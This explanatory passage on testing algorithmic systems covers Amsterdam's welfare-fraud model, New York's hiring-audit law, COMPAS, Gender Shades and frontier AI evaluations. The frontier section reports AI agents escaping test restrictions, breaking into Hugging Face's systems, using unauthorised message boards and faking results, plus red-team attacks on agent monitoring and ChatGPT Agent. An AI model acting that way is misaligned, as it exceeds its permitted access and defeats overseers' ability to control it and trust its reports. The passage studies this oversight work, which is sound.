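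A readable model can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. A curve for assets doesn't show whether the model wrongly flags more women than men, and Smart Check had no feature for sex to inspect, so the city had to compare results for different groups. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
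| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

TP is the number of people the model rightly flagged, FP the number it wrongly flagged, and TN the number it rightly did not flag. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

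The measures conflict because the groups differed in how many people needed investigation, at least according to the city's labels. The false positive share can be calculated in two ways:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = false positive rate × share needing no investigation

The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had flagged both groups equally often, and the same proportion of flags had been wrong in each, the false positive shares would also have been equal. The false positive rate would still have been higher for non-Dutch applicants, because those who needed no investigation made up a smaller share of that group. Only a model with no false positives could equalise all four measures.

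The city chose to equalise the false positive share so as to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The labels behind all of these figures were doubtful because they came from the judgements of city staff, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

#### Before the pilot

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which developers rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

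The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among those who hadn't needed it. This nearly removed the gap in false positive shares by nationality. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. The city hadn't tested for bias against parents. Lighthouse later found that gap using tests the city ran for it.

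Amsterdam also consulted an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates, whose objections led the city to drop some features, including age. In March 2022, the council asked the city to stop the project. It argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A bias test could not answer this objection, which would apply even if the model had the same error rates for every group.

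#### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to Lighthouse, the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations but was little better at finding the applications that deserved them.

Other accounts of the pilot differ. A project page on openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It says the pilot ran from April to August, whereas Lighthouse says it began in June. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with.

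The pilot may have included too few people to show whether the model was biased. Suppose it had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 96 of the men and 117 of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

A simpler explanation for part of the poor performance is that the limit of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks a higher limit would have reduced the number of flags but would not have corrected the new bias as easily.

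The project team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. According to the project page, however, the city stopped because it could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty, which no test could have done. Stopping was still reasonable on the evidence the city had, because the people it might wrongly investigate were applying for basic support.

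The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had also measured but not corrected.

Amsterdam's account is more credible than a favourable report would be because the city was willing to publish bad news. It gave Lighthouse the code and several versions of the model, although under privacy law only the city could run tests on the applicants' data. But its records were incomplete. The city couldn't recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of its new figures differed from those it had published. A design history file like the one Raji and colleagues propose might have prevented this.

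### Reviews at frontier AI developers

Internal testing matters even more at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, because few outsiders can use a model before its release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model during research, when its staff begin to use it, and when it is released to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use.

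Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. It also replays recorded tasks from its programming assistant, Codex, to see how the new model behaves. Real tasks may be harder for a model to recognise as a test. Another set of tests measures how easily people can monitor the model, for instance whether its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat.

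OpenAI runs further tests before public release, including automated attacks, and publishes results in a system card. It also looks again at the warnings its monitoring raised while staff were using the model. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

The company wants to combine such evidence into safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes these as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. A safety case has to explain how test scores support a conclusion, which a table of scores leaves readers to work out. For example, if the bank claimed that its model was safe to use in a recession, it would have to explain why results from a boom still applied, and a critic could challenge that explanation.

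OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its current documents may not meet that standard. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

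People inside the organisation judge the results of internal testing. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company's leaders could reject the group's recommendations. This may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

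OpenAI has acted on bad results in ways that slowed its own work, which is better evidence than a description of its procedures. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training in August. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. Later that month, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after an agent in training gained limited internet access.

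The August pause followed a failure during internal testing. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities before release when the models escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated, advised by the security company CrowdStrike, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports.

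## External testing in cooperation with the developer

METR and Redwood Research are independent of OpenAI, but their researchers could study the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave them access. They worked on its premises, with data it supplied, on terms they had negotiated with it. This is external aligned testing, which depends on the tested organisation's consent and often on its money. A government institute that examines a new language model by agreement with the company is in much the same position as a firm that a bank hires to test its systems.

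### What outsiders give up for access

An outside firm under contract can get nearly the same access as the bank's own reviewers. The bank also gains, because outsiders may notice what its own staff have stopped seeing. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using outsiders. In return, the company granting access usually gets a say in what the outsiders examine, how long they have and what they may publish.

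METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

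OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out its agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which the company had described in a public talk. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100.

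OpenAI later relaxed some of these limits. It had planned a single two-day visit, but when METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied more than four times as many records, which no outsider could have obtained without its help.

A tester that takes no payment can still have a reason to be lenient. METR relies on donations and took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. But it needs companies to invite it back. It acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage developers from bringing in investigators after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.

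The conflict is stronger for a firm that depends on such contracts for its income. Suppose the bank pays $50,000 a year for an audit of its lending model. If the firm fails the model, it may lose that income, and other banks may hire someone more lenient. If it passes a faulty model, it may lose nothing unless somebody else finds the fault. The firm can keep its client without lying, by choosing the more favorable of two reasonable measures or leaving a doubtful result out of the summary.

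### The comparison with financial auditing

Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt the next year after hiding large debts, and the scandal put Andersen out of business.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was meant to reduce this conflict for companies listed on American stock exchanges. It bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than managers, hire the auditor, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. A separate board inspects audit firms and can fine them.

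A company pays its financial auditor, but it can't avoid a bad opinion by skipping the audit, and detailed accounting standards limit how far the auditor can favor the company. Testers of AI systems mostly lack these safeguards, because a developer can often refuse to be tested and there may be no agreed standard for the result. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audits in fields from finance to environmental protection and found that nearly all had specific standards to define their scope. They also warn that a company may keep audit results secret under a non-disclosure agreement, or ignore them.

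### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

The required part of the audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 1,000 candidates could omit 15 Native Americans. The rules don't require figures on age or disability, or evidence that the tool picks people who do the job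 well.

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap near the top, where employers do most of their hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But suppose the employer interviews only the top 50, made up of 40 men and 10 women. Then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. The minimum calculation would not reveal this gap, though a careful auditor would report it.

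The rules set no pass mark either. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for either company or have a financial interest in it. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit based on other employers' candidates, who may differ from its own.

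#### How employers can leave themselves out

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a recruiter combines a software score with a CV review and an interview. The law applies if the score counts for 34% and the others for 33% each, but not if each counts for a third. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Few recruiters assign exact weights, which makes the decision even harder to check.

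In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a document's absence is lawful.

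Official checks have been weak too. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints makes little sense, because candidates who received no notice may not know that software assessed them. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so fines could add up, but only if the city discovers the use.

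The law also gives employers a reason to conclude that it doesn't apply to them. Publishing a poor ratio may help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim, while an employer that considers its tool exempt publishes nothing.

### Audit washing

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if people mistake it for approval. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit washing" for audits that give false assurance that a company is complying with norms or laws. It cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although Google had lost several court rulings in the same period, including some suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measured a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

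A company can also overstate what a real test shows. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI advertised its facial recognition as fully accurate for every demographic group, based on a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Besides complaints about accuracy, Clearview faced legal action over how it had collected pictures of faces.

Honest auditors can't hold a developer to account by themselves. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a civil rights lawyer. Their final report in 2020 called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and nothing in the arrangement obliged the company to adopt any. The German Marshall Fund credits the auditors with the necessary independence. But the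 audit lacked a standard for failure and someone able to enforce it, or in Bovens's terms, a forum that could impose consequences.

### Tests of frontier models

Testers of the most capable models have gradually won better terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a different arrangement, which METR tried with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early the next year. METR aimed to assess whether AI agents used inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

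| Exercise | Access | Time | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model, its written reasoning and answers to questions about its development | Four weeks before release | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Risk pilot at four companies, 2026 | The best internal models, their written reasoning and non-public information about their use | One month | Each company could redact its own information but could not veto the report |
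| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Agents' records and interviews with staff, but not the main model | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

METR concluded from the pilot that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to shut down. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

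The companies kept some influence after losing the veto. A company could withdraw before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing a bad result. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It says its wish for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions, though they may also reflect ordinary editorial caution.

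Testers may also have to show the developer their questions, which makes it easier to prepare a later model for the same test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, one company said that testers could ask it not to keep their queries, but that this wasn't always technically possible before release.

Testers who cooperate with the developer can find problems that no public test would. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But readers often have to trust the tester. For a review of Anthropic's risk report that spring, METR (2026) received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic requested no redactions that METR had to comment on, but the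 risk report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

#### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute also test models by agreement with developers. Neither depends on developers for its income, which removes one conflict of interest. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements as voluntary, so a company may be less willing to share its next model with an institute that has embarrassed it.

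In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. But the testers combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

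The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to the written reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the company changed its safeguards in response.

These are strong results, but most come from the company's own account. They show that the institutes can find specific faults that a developer is glad to fix. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if an institute advised against releasing a profitable model, because a voluntary agreement gives the institute no power to stop the release.

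### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Testers inside a company also depend on employees who explain the data and point out what to look at. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI maintains that the dismissals concerned confidentiality. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that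 the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that Korbak followed the existing policies while the company was still developing rules for an unprecedented investigation. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also write that Wang accidentally opened an executive's email, using access that the IT department had failed to remove, and promptly reported it. They worried that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to speak.

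The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that shares secrets with outsiders needs rules about who may disclose what, and breaking them could be a fair reason for dismissal. But an employee who has to guess what the rules allow will tell a tester less than one who knows. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of which account is correct.

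They also asked it to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Critics of the programme thought the access fell short of what Altman had pledged. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI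 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but agreed that it did not meet the pledge.

### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in parallel. Each gave the other access through its API and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The exercise doesn't fully match either kind of external testing, because both companies consented, as in aligned testing, but each might have gained customers if the other's models had looked unsafe.

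Each company reported both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, but gave fewer false answers than OpenAI's own reasoning models. Praise for a rival is fairly credible, because the tester has little reason to invent it. Silence about a rival's faults is harder to interpret, because each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, and both had an interest in the public's trust in AI.

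The exercise counts as aligned testing because each company controlled the other's access. Anthropic showed that control around the same time, when it cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, alleging a breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Their commercial rivalry is a reason to read the results with care, but it didn't make the testers independent of the companies they tested. All the models were already on sale, so no release depended on the outcome.

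### Ways to make testers less dependent

Accreditation would let a public body decide who is competent to test. The EU's AI Act uses accredited assessors called notified bodies, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes as independent organisations that member states designate to check high-risk systems. But under Article 43 of the Act, developers of credit-scoring and hiring systems assess their own compliance, so the bank's model would never need to go to a notified body. A developer that does need one can usually choose which. Accreditation can exclude incompetent testers, but an accredited firm would still want to keep its clients. It could also exclude small research groups that lack the resources for the paperwork.

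A regulator could instead assign testers and pay them from a common fund. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

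The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not have produced the whole effect. Pollution is also easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit. Two competent teams might disagree about what counts as a dangerous language model. Developers could also object that a regulator might assign them a firm that lacks the necessary skill, or one they don't trust with their secrets. These objections seem weaker for a lending model, where a regulator could specify the data and the measure.

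Public reporting would let others judge the tester as well as the system. A report could state who paid, what access the testers had, what the company removed and whether anyone withdrew. METR already publishes much of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a further proposal to have outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to let them run the models and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

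Some secrecy is justified, since publishing an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers and publishing test questions lets developers train on them. Testers can address these problems by delaying publication of flaws and keeping some questions private. A harder problem is that a company may refuse testing if it knows the results will be published. METR let companies withdraw silently, partly to maintain good relations with them, and some might not have joined otherwise. A legal duty to accept testing would remove the choice to refuse, but New York's experience suggests that the law must also clearly define which systems it covers and give someone the staff to check compliance.

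## External testing against the developer's interests

Journalists investigating the bank's lending and lawyers acting for people it has refused don't need the bank's consent. Their testing is adversarial because they gain from finding a fault in the model and have no obligations to the bank.

The incentive affects where testers look. A firm under contract has little reason to go beyond the agreed measures, but a lawyer for the 32-year-old will look hardest at how the model treats people of that age. Journalists often start from complaints, so they may find a harm the bank never thought to measure. The bank has no say over publication, so it can't withhold a bad result.

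The same incentive can distort the findings. A newspaper probably won't publish a test that finds nothing wrong. If it compares refusal rates for 20 groups and prints only the widest gap, that gap may be due to chance. Readers therefore need the tester's data and methods to check the result.

### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The best-known test of this kind examined COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Rudin compared with a list of three rules. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) explains how reporters tested the score without seeing the formula. They chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

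In response to a public records request, the sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

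COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low. ProPublica treated scores above 4 as predictions of reoffending and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It had enough follow-up data on 7,214 people, most of whom were black or white.

| Outcome and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
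| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had received a higher score (805 of 1,795), compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

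Northpointe replied that a higher score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants. The table supports this too. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) were arrested again.

#### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by an equation:

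FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, which ProPublica emphasised (45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones). PPV, which Northpointe emphasised, is the share of people with higher scores who had a new arrest. FNR is the share of people with a new arrest who had received a low score, and p is the share of the whole group with a new arrest. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

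In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people are later arrested again, and in group B, 300 are. In both groups, the score labels 60% of the people who are rearrested as high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| High-risk label, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 300 / 500 = 60% | 180 / 300 = 60% |
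| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to receive it. The developer could raise group B's rate to 40% by wrongly labelling another 160 people. Only 180 of the 460 labels in group B (39%) would then be correct, so the label would no longer be equally reliable in both groups.

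In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, so some imbalance was unavoidable as long as higher scores meant the same in both groups. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cutoff too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, without a cutoff.

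Arithmetic alone can't show which measure matters more. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk people a longer penalty. If a high-risk score added 12 months, a black defendant who would not have reoffended could expect an extra 5.4 months on average, and a white one 2.8 months. Northpointe's reply doesn't remove that difference, but equalising the error rates would give judges scores that meant different things for black and white defendants.

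Both sides also relied on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often black defendants commit crimes.

ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work for mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) praised the use of public records but found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This error inflated the arrest rates and affected the figures Northpointe emphasised, but not the false positive and false negative rates.

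### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

ProPublica could compare thousands of defendants, but it couldn't tell any of them whether their own score was right, which is what Eric Loomis wanted to know about his. Wisconsin prosecutors charged him with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report in his file rated him high-risk on all three of its scales.

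The judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. The sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new hearing because he couldn't examine how COMPAS had produced the score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows how little anyone in the case knew about how COMPAS worked. Loomis could check a list of 21 questions and answers, including the number of his past arrests, but not the weight of any answer, so he might have shown that a figure was wrong but not that it mattered. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

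The court ruled against him. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute the answers and the score. The judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

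The court also required a written warning with every COMPAS report. The warning had to state, among other things, that the weights were secret, that nobody had yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities. The studies the court cited included ProPublica's, published seven weeks earlier. ProPublica's reporters had influenced a court that could restrict the score's use, without having a contract or access to the formula.

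A warning is still a poor substitute for a test, because a judge who reads that the weights are secret doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017.

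### Gender Shades

Outsiders can sometimes test a product by using it. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The two existing sets of test pictures they examined were of little use for measuring how well such systems work on darker-skinned women, because about 80% of the people in one set and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

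They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist provided the final labels for skin type. They then compared the systems' errors across four groups that combined sex and skin type.

All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The portraits had neutral or smiling faces and steady lighting, so the systems might have done worse on ordinary photographs. The researchers' position was less purely adversarial than a defence lawyer's, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research and one of the three systems was Microsoft's.

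The study named the companies, so researchers could check how they responded. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Within seven months of the original audit, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii had all released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women that were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original study had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37%, and Kairos, a smaller company, had a rate of 22.50%. This suggests that publicity helped, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have differed from the named companies all along. The named companies also knew what kind of pictures their systems had done badly on, and may have improved more on those portraits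 than on the pictures their customers use.

Raji and colleagues note that before Gender Shades, NIST's regular tests of facial recognition didn't measure differences between demographic groups. When NIST measured them in 2019, it found that the risk of misidentification for some Asian and African American people was as much as 100 times the risk for white men.

### Testing software used as evidence

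Defence lawyers have a stronger reason than journalists to look for faults, since a client's freedom may depend on finding them, but they often lack a method. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for programs whose output prosecutors use as evidence, such as DNA-matching software. Laboratories already validate this software, but they choose the test conditions. Under the proposal, the defence would choose conditions like those of its client's case and look for ones in which the software fails.

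An average error rate can hide such a failure. Suppose a program makes 9 errors on 900 mixtures of DNA from two people and 16 errors on 100 mixtures from four people. Its overall error rate is 2.5%, which is within a 5% limit. But if the sample in the case contains DNA from four people, the relevant rate is 16%.

The defence first pools data from existing validation studies. It then picks features of the case that could affect the program. If the crime-scene sample contained 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, the defence might select all test samples with 95 to 105 picograms. It might make a second selection by the number of people in the mixture, and a third by both features together. Finally, it chooses a measure and sets a pass mark for it. The measure might be how often the program wrongly includes innocent people.

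Call the program A, each selection of test cases Q and the whole collection of selections F. The program passes only if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

so one bad result is enough to fail it. If a selection contains too few cases to estimate the error rate with confidence, the program fails that check too. This puts the burden on whoever wants to rely on the software. If nobody has tested it on samples like the defendant's, the defence can use that gap as an argument.

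The method would also work for other software. A gunshot detector might be accurate on a quiet street but not during fireworks, and a program that identifies people in videos might do badly at night. A defendant like Loomis could ask for a risk score's error rate among people of similar age and record.

The defence could make any program fail by selecting only cases the program is known to get wrong. Abebe and colleagues point out that courts exclude irrelevant evidence, so the prosecution could object to such a selection, but they leave open how a judge should settle the dispute. Even a sound program will probably fail some check by chance if the defence runs enough of them. Twenty features already give 190 possible pairs, so a court should ask how many selections the defence tried.

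### What stands in the testers' way

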